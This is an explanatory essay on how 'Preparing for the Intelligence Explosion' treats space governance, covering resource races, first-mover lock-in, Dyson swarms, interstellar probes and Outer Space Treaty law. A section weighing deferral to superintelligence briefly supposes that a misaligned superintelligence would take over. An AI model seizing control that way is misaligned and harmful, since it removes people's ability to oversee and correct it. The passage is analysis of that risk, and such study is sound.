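# Space Governance and Off-World Resources in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

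## What the paper argues about space, and why it says to act early

Space governance consists of the treaties, national laws, institutions and informal norms that regulate what states and companies do beyond Earth. It is based on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and much of it now deals with satellites, debris and weapons. A few writers also work on the longer-term question of who should get off-world resources if people ever become able to use them on a large scale. These resources are the energy, materials and locations beyond Earth, from orbits and asteroids to other star systems.

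William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse tied that question to artificial intelligence in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They published the paper in March 2025 through Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit with private donors, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in June. According to its *About us* page, Forethought focuses on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to its staff pages, MacAskill was previously an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford, and Moorhouse had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Longview Philanthropy.

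Space takes up only a few passages of a long paper. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people will face many hard-to-reverse decisions besides how to align AI, or make it pursue the goals its developers intend. One of these is how to divide off-world resources. They are responding mainly to the view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, AI takes over if alignment fails and solves all other problems if it succeeds.

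### From AI research to off-world industry

The argument starts with the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the effort available from AI was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability became roughly ten times cheaper each year while the computing power for running models grew two and a half times. While AI does little of the research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most AI research and the total research effort of AI systems grows extremely fast. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a version that runs on better software alone from versions that also need better chips or more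 chip factories.

Technology would speed up by less than research effort does, because each discovery tends to make the next one harder and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of ordinary progress would fit into a decade if research effort rose about 600-fold over that decade. Their conservative scenario has it rising ten-million-fold. Elsewhere they put the low end at ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match, but both figures are far above 600-fold. They accept that slow experiments and scarce laboratories would hold some fields back, but answer that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields need few experiments, and that abundant AI labour would get far more out of each experiment in the rest.

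An industrial explosion could follow the intelligence explosion. Today's factory machines still need people, so adding more machines eventually stops raising output. That limit would disappear if AI could do the thinking and dextrous robots the physical work. Robots could then build factories, power plants and chips, and the factories could build more robots. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" identifies two barriers, controlling robots and making them cheaply. Control is largely an AI problem, which the intelligence explosion would already be solving, and mass-produced goods usually get cheaper as cumulative output rises. In the paper's forecast, growth starts gradually because people would still have to build the first generations of robots, but output might then double every few years or even months. *The industrial explosion*, a later work by MacAskill's Forethought colleagues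 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, adds a stage of AI-directed human labour before the robot factories and a stage of nanotechnology after them.

Space matters to this argument for two reasons. A compressed century of progress would include the advances in rockets and robotics that people might otherwise expect by about 2125. And an industry that keeps doubling will eventually have more energy and raw material available to it in space than on Earth. Under this argument, asteroid mining and interstellar probes arrive decades or centuries sooner, while legislatures and treaty conferences keep working at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the years from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

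"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that an intelligence explosion this century is "more likely than not" and that a start within a decade is a serious possibility. It also describes ways the explosion could fail to happen, such as an end to the gains from ever larger training runs. It recommends preparing anyway, because little would be lost by doing much of the preparation if the explosion never came.

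### What counts as a grand challenge

The paper's term for decisions of this weight is "grand challenge": a development whose handling significantly changes how good the future is. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this exact in a footnote. Take the value of a future in which humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly, and the value of one in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperates to bring about the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the gap between the two:

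|change in expected value| ≥ 0.001 × (value of the ideal future − value of extinction)

This is a lower bar than existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The paper's example is a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. If value is proportional to resources, the regime's share is worth nothing and everyone else uses theirs ideally, then a one-in-ten chance of the seizure lowers the future's expected value by 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%, which meets the threshold.

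Nobody could measure this quantity, because its definition relies on the probabilities an idealised observer would hold and on the correct theory of value. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives no figure for space, but the definition explains why the paper takes space so seriously. If nearly all resources lie beyond Earth, even a modest change in who gets them, or in what the owners do with them, could meet a threshold of one part in a thousand.

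### Two races for resources

MacAskill and Moorhouse think space governance could matter enormously in two ways. The first concerns the Solar System.

1. Energy and many scarce materials are far more plentiful beyond Earth, so with continued growth off-world industry could dwarf industry on Earth.
2. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could get to them first.
3. Territory tends to outlast the lead that won it.
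4. Taking these resources requires no war, and need not make anyone else poorer in absolute terms.

The conclusion is that one country or company could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance over all the others. To support the third premise, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" cites Russia, whose territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and which remains powerful largely because of the land it inherited. A footnote adds that latecomers would have to escape Earth's gravity, while an established rival would already be in space. The paper's discussion of concentrated power raises the same worry: a leader could build solar farms in space or on the high seas, and others would find its presence hard to challenge, whatever the law. Still, the paper suggests that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still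 could if exclusive grabs were clearly illegal.

The other argument concerns the stars.

1. Once industry exists off Earth, settling other star systems becomes feasible soon afterwards, because a probe need carry only information and the machinery to start growing, with no living people aboard.
2. The energy for launching probes to billions of galaxies is small beside the Sun's output.
3. Nothing travels faster than light, so a first mover could be on its way before rivals were able to stop it.
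4. Star systems are defence-dominant: holding one is much cheaper than conquering it.

Whoever arrived first would therefore keep what they took, and the initial allocation of star systems would persist indefinitely, which the paper calls lock-in. Moorhouse and MacAskill are least sure of the fourth premise. In a footnote, they say they know of no standard treatment of the question and note that popular portrayals of interstellar war tend to favour the attacker.

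Resources inside the Solar System and those beyond it matter for different reasons. MacAskill put this more sharply in a later essay, *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*. Resources inside the Solar System could give one country or company more power than the rest of the world combined, while almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie outside it. Interstellar launches require industry in space, so whoever won the race for the Solar System's resources would start the race to other stars ahead. For both, MacAskill and Moorhouse want international agreements early enough to replace an all-out race with a process that more countries accept.

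### What changed after 2022

Moorhouse made an earlier case for this field in *Space governance* (2022), a problem profile for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded. Much of the profile is about conflict between states on Earth, orbital debris and the danger of settling long-run questions too soon. It treats advanced AI as a complication that might help or hinder.

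80,000 Hours has since updated its *Space governance* profile, where AI now appears mainly as a reason not to work on space governance. The profile describes a slow route to space, taking a century or more, and a fast one using self-replicating probes. Moorhouse ties the fast route to AI-driven progress. But he reasons that transformative AI will probably arrive before any wide settlement of space and may disrupt whatever rules exist by then, so it might be better to work on AI instead.

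In the 2025 paper, the same sequence of events becomes a reason to work on space. If AI comes first and settlement follows within years, today's rules have far less time to fade. Moorhouse's profile raises the concern that early efforts will get "washed out" by later decisions, which is more likely the further off settlement is. A shorter wait only partly eases that concern, because the upheaval that shortens it could also destroy the institutions meant to maintain the rules. The paper also puts more emphasis than the profile on resources inside the Solar System as a route to dominance on Earth, and it leans towards the view that defence has the advantage in a conflict between star systems, a question the profile leaves open.

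### Why not leave it to superintelligence?

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the objection that alignment is the only thing to prepare for now. On this view, large-scale use of space will probably come after superintelligence. A badly misaligned superintelligence would take over, and human property rules in space would no longer matter, while an aligned one could design better rules than anyone could write today.

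"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" accepts much of this. Searching for drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search much faster, and nanotechnology can mostly wait. The point about takeover also stands. Rules for space matter only if people keep control, so someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should give them 40% of the weight they would have if takeover were impossible. But the paper argues that some opportunities to act will close before the advice arrives, including some in space governance.

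"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues for acting early partly because early rules could set lasting precedents. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. Rules for asteroid mining could then shape later and much larger claims. The evidence for that date is thin. They disclose that it comes mostly from personal correspondence with senior international civil servants, alongside a United Nations planning document. One durable treaty also doesn't show that rules survive an economic revolution. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Moorhouse advises readers to start out very sceptical that a "space constitution" written today would last long enough to matter, and he allows that acting now could fix in place worse rules than people would choose later.

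Negotiating treaties can also take years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily shorten this much. Ministers have to be persuaded and parliaments have to vote. But the two also predict AI diplomats that broker deals between rivals and AI systems that enforce them, which weakens their argument. It still has some force, because such tools would speed up drafting and checking more than consent.

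One reason the paper gives for acting early is that people can strike some bargains only while nobody knows who will lead, a condition for which it borrows the phrase "veil of ignorance." The United States and China could each promise now that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The paper argues that both should want this deal now, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of them, whereas a side that has already won has no reason to agree.

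The two options give the same share on average, so the preference depends on the first fifth of the resources being worth more than each later fifth. To illustrate with figures that are not from the paper, suppose each side values a share at its square root. A party with a 20% chance of everything would then settle for a guaranteed 4%. Overconfident sides can still reach a deal. If one government rates its chance of winning at 70% and its rival rates its own at 50%, they would accept guaranteed shares of 49% and 25%, which leaves 26% to bargain over. Once the first government knows it has won, it would accept nothing less than 100%, so a deal is no longer possible.

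The result changes if governments value every extra galaxy as much as the last. Two such governments, with the same hopes of winning as before, would demand 70% and 50%, a total of 120%. A government that cares mainly about outweighing its rival would be no easier to satisfy. Any bargain also has to hold once the winner is known and could break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that a similar promise by a leading power would be very hard to make credible, and they hope AI will help.

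"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" proposes an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without wide approval. This is more modest than dividing up the stars, and it accepts much of the case for deferral. Superintelligent advisers may well be better than today's diplomats at working out who should own other stars, but their advice is of little use if someone has already launched. A ban would keep the question open until governments had that advice and had thought about it. Comparatively little would be lost by waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Moorhouse quotes in the profile, points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Only the ban cannot wait for the advisers, since it has to be in force before anyone is able to launch.

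## Checking whether a first mover could gain lasting control

### How big the prize is, and how soon anyone could take it

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. It blocks a disc of light with the planet's own radius (6,371 km), while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun (149.6 million km), so Earth's share is (6,371 km ÷ 149.6 million km)² ÷ 4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the share as "two-billionths", which is about four times too high if read literally. MacAskill and Moorhouse presumably meant one part in two billion, and the difference doesn't affect their argument.

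"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also claims that capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would multiply human energy use more than a billionfold. This is correct. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the useful work would come to 3.8 × 10²² watts. Humans use about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts, roughly 0.01% of the power that reaches Earth as sunlight. The ratio is a little over two billion.

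A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, and how long they take depends on how fast industry can replicate itself.

| Energy use | Multiple of today's | Doublings | At 2.5 years each | At six months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 100 | 6.6 | 17 years | 3 years |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 10,000 | 13.3 | 33 years | 7 years |
| A billion times today's use | 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 75 years | 15 years |

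Both doubling times come from illustrations in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The 2.5-year figure is based on an automated factory that can build another in two years, with three-quarters of factories doing so at any time. The six-month figure is based on a $100,000 robot that works five times the hours of a worker paid $50,000 a year, so it earns back its price within half a year. That is a payback period, which is weak evidence of how fast anyone could physically build robots, and it would lengthen as robots lowered the price of their work. So "quickly" could mean anything from fifteen years to a lifetime. MacAskill and Moorhouse think peak growth could be much faster still, since fruit flies can double their mass in under a week, but industrial growth, unlike that of fruit flies, requires mining metals.

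*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a separate estimate. It models machines taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use a tenth of the collected energy to throw material into space, and need five years to turn that material into working collectors. Each new collector supplies power for more mining. In the model, Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

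The collecting area in this model doubles about 55 times, or once every seven months on average, despite the five-year wait. This is possible because each square metre of collector powers the launch of enough material each year to build more than a hundred others. The model's weakness is its assumption that only energy is scarce, so launchers, refineries and factories appear as soon as there is power to run them. An industrial explosion would have to come close to achieving this.

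Earth still has a good deal of room for growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans could supply a hundred times today's energy use. Their estimate assumes that all of that sunlight becomes usable power, so real panels would need several times the area. The project would also need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times their total for known and estimated undiscovered resources, so it would require mining much poorer ores or finding substitutes. Heat sets a harder limit. They calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by about 25°C. A country could still grow a hundredfold, and perhaps much more, before it needed to expand into space.

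### Does a lead become dominance?

One country or company could gain lasting control at any of three stages: on Earth, through the most powerful AI or self-copying factories; around the Sun, through a swarm of solar collectors; or among other stars. Each later stage matters only if nobody has already gained lasting control at an earlier one. Earth still has so much room for growth that control may be mostly settled there before the second stage begins.

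Russia's history is decent evidence that a country can keep land after losing the advantage that won it, but weak evidence that having more land makes a country dominant. Russia's territory grew fifty-fold over some 350 years, or about one doubling every sixty years, and Russia was not dominant at the end of that period. In 1905 it lost a war to Japan, a far smaller country.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also offers a toy model of how a lead could widen. In the model, an economy's size follows e^(t²), so its growth rate keeps rising, and the leader is one unit of time ahead of the follower on the same curve. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times the size of the follower's, or about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, this ratio would stay constant. But the model assumes that the two economies don't trade, the follower can't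 copy the leader, and neither runs out of resources.

Tom Davidson relaxes those assumptions in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). With trade, the size of the trading bloc is what counts, so a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the other three-quarters if they trade with one another. It would need more than half. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, but he considers copying a more serious obstacle. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so the country would earn the most from its AI by using it to direct production abroad, and the new robots would be abroad too. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

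Davidson argues that space would make a country dominant only if the grab for resources is winner-takes-all. Otherwise, a country with 60% of world output might take 60% of the Solar System's resources, leaving its share unchanged. Space could still matter a great deal in that case, because it would entrench an existing lead. Davidson imagines a country that has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Normally the others would catch up once there was little left to invent, but they couldn't if the country had meanwhile taken 90% of the Solar System's resources.

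Whether the grab is winner-takes-all depends largely on how late the second mover starts. If a swarm's collecting area grows 80-fold in its first four years, which is slower than the average pace in the Mercury model, a rival starting four years late would need 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion rather than $500 million. If the rival invested only as much as the leader had, and both kept growing at the same rate until together they covered the Sun, the leader would get almost 99% of the light. With a one-year delay the leader would get 75%, and with a three-month delay 57%.

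A four-year delay is close to winner-takes-all, while a three-month delay is close to Davidson's proportional split. The short delay seems more likely among serious competitors. Anyone able to build self-copying industry in space could presumably also build it on Earth, and would already be racing to do so. Waiting four years would mean giving up four years of explosive growth. A large state could still afford $40 billion after a four-year delay, but not the $3.2 trillion that the same arithmetic gives after eight years.

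Secrecy could lengthen the delay. Thin collectors are hard to see from Earth, and a company could pass off the early stages as asteroid mining. But developing the missing technology would probably take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. The leader would also have to keep its machines working under constant radiation and send power or goods across the Solar System. However, whoever built closer to the Sun could shade everyone else's collectors, which would make a single winner more likely.

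### Can followers still leave Earth?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that gravity would favour whoever was already in space. Escaping Earth takes at least 63 megajoules per kilogram, about 17 kilowatt-hours, or a couple of dollars' worth of electricity. Rockets cost vastly more than that, but the leader had to pay for them too. A follower that had to launch every collector from the ground would be at a hopeless disadvantage against a rival building from asteroids. But if it could launch a small factory that copied itself, it would have to lift only that small mass, and only once, so gravity would make catching up harder without ruling it out.

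Orbital debris could be a more serious barrier, because a boom in launches might set off a chain of collisions in which each wreck creates more fragments. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note he describes as rough, Moorhouse estimates that a rocket leaving Earth today has about a one-in-two-million chance of a mission-ending collision. The risk is low because the rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes, while satellites spend years there. He then assumes a severe accidental build-up of debris that makes the crossing 500,000 times more dangerous. Each launch would suffer 0.25 mission-ending collisions on average, so the chance of getting through would be e^(−0.25), or 78%.

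Operators would therefore need about 1.28 launches for each success, which would raise costs by 28%, not counting lost cargo. The estimate leaves out shielding and clean-up, which would reduce losses, and debris from failed launches, which would increase them. Satellites in low orbit would be at far greater risk than departing rockets. Still, on these figures, accidental debris is unlikely to keep latecomers from leaving Earth.

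### What it would take to reach other stars

On settlement beyond the Solar System, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate ten billion 1 kg probes to 99% of the speed of light, one for every galaxy that people could possibly reach. Each probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where γ is about 7.09 at that speed. This gives 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules per probe and 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules in total, which the Sun emits in about 14 seconds.

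That figure covers only kinetic energy. The claim draws on work by Armstrong and Sandberg, who assume that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power and that launchers waste half of it. They also allow for 40 probes per galaxy at this speed, because hitting a speck of dust would destroy a probe. With those allowances, the time rises from 14 seconds to just under an hour. A swarm that caught only 0.1% of the Sun's light would still need only about 40 days.

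Stopping is much harder. A probe has to carry its own means of braking, and the fuel adds to the mass that the launcher must accelerate. The relativistic rocket equation gives

launch mass ÷ arrival mass = exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ u)

where v is the probe's speed, c the speed of light, and u the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. Armstrong and Sandberg put u at 0.567 for antimatter rockets, 0.084 for fusion and 0.040 for fission. Their replicator, the part that arrives and starts building, weighs 30 grams. To stop it from 99% of light speed, an antimatter probe would need to weigh about 3 kg at launch, and a fusion probe more than a billion tonnes. They therefore pair the weaker rockets with lower speeds, which put fewer galaxies within reach.

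| Braking method | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies targeted | Time to collect the energy, 30 g replicator | Same, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

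All these times assume a complete swarm working on nothing else. The 1 kg probes in the headline claim match the bottom row, where only the expansion of the universe slows the probe. This method works only for very distant targets. Magnetic sails might brake a probe without fuel, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave them out to keep the design conservative.

The last two columns matter most. The 500-tonne figure comes from a cautious 1980 design for a self-copying probe, while the 30-gram figure is extrapolated from acorns and bacteria. Using the heavier figure instead of the lighter one turns hours into centuries or millennia. Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and start an industrial civilisation, though a century of compressed progress might produce one.

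Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable. The number of probes needed per galaxy rises exponentially with the density of dust. They calculate that the furthest galaxies would need 31 probes each, which they round up to 40. If large particles were ten times as common, the same formula would give about 700 trillion. Dust is also thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so probes might first have to set up staging posts outside it. These problems don't rule out trips to nearby stars, which are far closer than other galaxies.

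A head start also matters less over long distances. A probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed would need about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram as one travelling at 99%, but it could leave a year later and still overtake the slower probe on any journey longer than about 110 light years. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across. The first to launch would therefore have an advantage around nearby stars, but the fastest probe that survives the trip would reach other galaxies first.

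### Would the first owner keep them?

Arriving first gives lasting ownership only if star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that nobody has the resources to take them by force. Even a weak owner could then keep a system, as MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and systems would change hands only by trade or gift. This would be true whether systems originally went to the first to arrive or to the highest bidder at an auction. MacAskill concedes that past periods of defence-dominance were temporary, since attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. His argument holds only if the advantage lasts until there are no important weapons left to invent.

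*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage. First, the enormous distances between star systems mean that attacks take a lot of resources and that there is less to fight over. Some scholars think South America's difficult terrain helped limit wars between its states in a similar way. Second, a defender could surround its star system with dust, which would destroy almost anything arriving near the speed of light. The paper doesn't develop either reason further.

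The AI researcher Beren Millidge has since written a fuller analysis, which Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented in 2026. Millidge imagines a war between two civilisations that each fill a galaxy. Lasers give no warning, but between neighbouring galaxies the attacker aims with information 2.5 million years old and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moves unpredictably is safe. Projectiles can steer, but one travelling at 90% of light speed gives the defender about 250,000 years to see it coming and deflect it. Invasion fleets do worst because they must carry fuel for braking and the defender could see their exhaust for thousands of years, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026).

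This advantage is much smaller at the distances that matter for early settlement. If the same projectile were fired from the nearest star, about four light years away, the defender would have less than six months' warning, and the attacker's information would be four years old rather than millions of years old. Wiblin stresses that the defender's advantage applies to mature civilisations that have scattered into billions of moving habitats. Those clustered around predictable objects are easy targets, and he includes a swarm around our own Sun. Scattering also wastes some energy, so owners would have to give up part of the territory's value to hold it safely.

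A newly landed replicator would be weaker still, with no dust cloud, no lasers and hardly any industry. If a rival's probe arrived a few months later, the two would fight on nearly equal terms. The first settlers are most likely to gain permanent ownership if they have time to build defences before a rival arrives. That would take perhaps years or decades, but nobody has worked out how long.

Experience in Earth orbit offers little guidance, because satellites a few hundred kilometres up are a poor model for fortified star systems light years apart. Strategists also disagree about orbit itself. Many think it favours the attacker, but Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls that a misperception and recommends investing in strong defences.

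Defence-dominance could also work against the country that launched the probes. A colony a hundred light years away would be hard to discipline if it were hard to conquer, so it could ignore its founders. MacAskill describes a way around this in a discussion of institutions run by AI. Founders could give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store many copies of the AI, and regularly check its successors against the original. Probes carrying such a system might keep enforcing the constitution without orders from home. That would require a reliable way to give an AI a goal and keep it fixed for millions of years. Without one, the first mover might settle other star systems but lose control of them to its descendants.

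## Checking what present space law allows

### The rules in the Outer Space Treaty

A country racing for the Solar System's resources would have an easier time if taking them were legal. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, is the main law on the question. It has 118 parties, according to Barentine and Venkatesan (2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*). The United Nations (2002) published the treaty's text together with the four space treaties that followed. Five of the Outer Space Treaty's seventeen articles matter most for off-world resources.

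- Article I lets every state explore and use outer space freely, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It also requires them to do so "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but the treaty has no rule for sharing any benefits.
- Article II contains the non-appropriation principle. No state may make outer space or a celestial body its own, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying a place, or "by any other means".
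- Article VI makes states answer for what their companies do in space. Each state must authorise its companies' activities and keep supervising them.
- Article IX obliges states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests. A state that expects its plans to cause "potentially harmful interference" must consult the others first, but they have no veto.
- Article XVI allows any party to leave one year after giving written notice.

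A year is short compared with the decades a collector swarm might take to build, so a government could give notice of withdrawal when it launched its first mining machines and be out of the treaty long before it had taken much. Many lawyers think non-appropriation has also become customary law, which would bind a state even after it left the treaty. But custom depends on what states do, and a dominant space power that ignored the rule would be helping to change it. The other parties also could not tighten the treaty against that power's will, because under Article XV an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

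### Owning the ore but not the ground

Article II doesn't mention material that someone has dug up and carried away, and lawyers disagree about whether a miner may own it.

On the permissive reading, the article bars ownership of places but not of materials taken from them, just as a fishing crew can own its catch although nobody owns the high seas. The freedom to use space would also be worth little to miners who couldn't keep what they mined. Governments have treated the lunar samples they collected as their own since the Apollo landings, and in 1993 Sotheby's auctioned a few grains of Soviet moon rock.

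On the restrictive reading, a celestial body is only its material, so taking the material means taking the body. Article II lists "use" among the forbidden means of appropriation. A government also cannot grant a company title to something the government has no right to own. Collecting samples is a poor precedent for mining because Article I separately protects scientific investigation.

Both sides can cite the Moon Agreement of 1979, which also covers the rest of the Solar System except Earth. It bars anyone from owning natural resources "in place", which suggests that they can become property once a miner removes them. But it also calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to set up an international mining regime when mining "is about to become feasible". That regime would have to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for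 developing countries and countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. Finnigan (2023) reads this as permission to mine under international management.

The Moon Agreement is therefore an early if–then agreement, a commitment that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. The condition is vague, and few states have accepted the agreement. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, none of which is among the five countries that have landed on the Moon. India signed in 1982 but has not ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and left a year later. According to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, no state had withdrawn from a UN space treaty before. Finnigan suspects that Saudi Arabia left because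 of the mining rules, but the Saudi government gave no reason.

Several countries have written the permissive reading into national law. The United States passed a law in 2015 that entitles its citizens to own and sell the space resources they recover, while disclaiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg followed in 2017 and Japan in 2021. Under Japan's law, a company with a government permit owns material once it takes possession of it in line with its approved plan. The United Arab Emirates has a similar law, which, according to 80,000 Hours, extends to any company with a headquarters or subsidiary there, so a company that dislikes one country's rules can look for a country whose rules it prefers.

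The Artemis Accords take the same position internationally. The United States and seven other countries signed these non-binding principles in 2020 to guide exploration of the Moon and beyond. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* quotes their main sentence on resources, which states that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" means some extraction could still count as appropriation, but the Accords don't specify how much.

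Support for the Accords grew quickly in 2026. Portugal became the 60th signatory in January (SpacePolicyOnline, *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal*, 2026) and Vietnam the 78th in October (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026). Countries can sign without joining an American bloc. Serbia was already taking part in China's planned lunar research station when it signed (*Serbia and Mauritius joined the Artemis Agreements*).

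State practice can settle the meaning of a vague treaty, and here it increasingly favours mining, but it hasn't settled the question yet. At least 40 parties to the Outer Space Treaty, including China and Russia, have not signed the Artemis Accords. Still, a company planning to mine the Moon under American law has much less to fear from the restrictive reading of the treaty today than it would have had in 1979.

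### From a few grams to another star

The law becomes less certain as the scale of extraction grows. In 2023, NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft returned about 120 grams of the asteroid Bennu, roughly one part in 600 billion of its 73 million tonnes. This was plainly lawful, since even the restrictive reading allows scientific sampling. The Moon Agreement also lets its parties collect and keep samples, though it encourages them to share. Selling a sample is more contentious because the seller can no longer rely on the freedom of science.

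Now suppose a company consumes all of Bennu. Fishing is no longer a good comparison, because a fishing crew leaves the sea for others. Once the asteroid is gone, nobody can have free access to any part of it, and owning the material no longer differs from owning the place. The American law of 2015 sets no limit on quantity, so a company could acquire a whole asteroid a tonne at a time without ever claiming to own the asteroid itself. A defender of the company might argue that a small rock isn't a "celestial body", a term the treaty leaves undefined. The treaty forbids any state to claim Bennu, but it is an open question whether a company may use it up. Because there are so many asteroids, other countries might let the first case pass, and it would then become a precedent.

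A solar collector swarm raises the question on a far larger scale. A simple argument suggests that building one is already legal. The Parker Solar Probe has orbited the Sun on solar power since 2018 without legal trouble, space agencies have kept the asteroid material they collected, and American law lets companies mine more. Mining, building collectors and gathering sunlight therefore all have some precedent, and the treaty sets no limit on how many objects anyone may put in orbit around the Sun.

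This case is persuasive for the early stages of a swarm, which matter most if a head start decides the outcome. It is weaker for a swarm that catches most of the Sun's light. Article II covers appropriation by use and by any other means, so a series of lawful steps could add up to an unlawful result. A swarm that shaded everyone else's collectors would also interfere with their use of space, so its owner would at least have to consult them. Nobody knows how large a swarm would have to be to violate the treaty. Similarly, MacAskill writes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that it is "currently unclear" which private uses of space resources would violate it.

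The treaty leaves another gap because its drafters had in mind objects built on Earth and launched. Article VIII preserves ownership of objects "launched into outer space", including those built on a celestial body. Collectors that robots assemble in open space from asteroid metal fit this wording poorly. Governments would probably read the article broadly enough to cover them, but they have never had to.

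A probe sent to another star would fall under the Outer Space Treaty, because "outer space" has no outer boundary. The Moon Agreement applies only within the Solar System. Flying past another star would be ordinary exploration. Landing and building in its system would be use, which Article I permits, but Article II would bar any state from claiming the system as territory. That ban would have little practical effect if the system's owners could hold it by force.

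Article VI may be the best existing ground for refusing such a launch. It requires governments to keep a company's activities under "continuing supervision", but a government would wait more than eight years for a reply from a probe at the nearest star. If the probe copied itself and the copies travelled on, supervision would soon be practically impossible. A government that took the duty seriously could refuse to license any self-copying probe it could not supervise. But the article leaves each government to judge its own companies, and it provides no comparable supervisor for a government's own probes.

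### Holding a lunar peak without claiming it

Control without ownership could arise much sooner on the Moon. At the lunar poles the Sun stays close to the horizon, and a few high ridges and crater rims get sunlight almost all year. These places are valuable for solar power because nights elsewhere in the region last for weeks. In *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (2016), Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski put their total area at about one square kilometre.

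They imagine a country placing a telescope on one of the peaks to observe the Sun. The telescope would work only if nobody disturbed it, so the country could ask others to stay away, citing the duties of due regard and non-interference in Article IX. It would claim no territory and would be doing science, which the treaty protects, but it would have the peak to itself for as long as the telescope ran.

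Solar panels could have a similar effect. The Sun never rises more than about 1.5 degrees above the horizon at the lunar poles, so a ten-metre mast on level ground casts a shadow at least about 380 metres long. The shadow turns a full circle each month, sweeping nearly half a square kilometre. Real peaks are not level, so the exact area would differ, but a handful of masts could plausibly leave little room for anyone else who wanted uninterrupted light.

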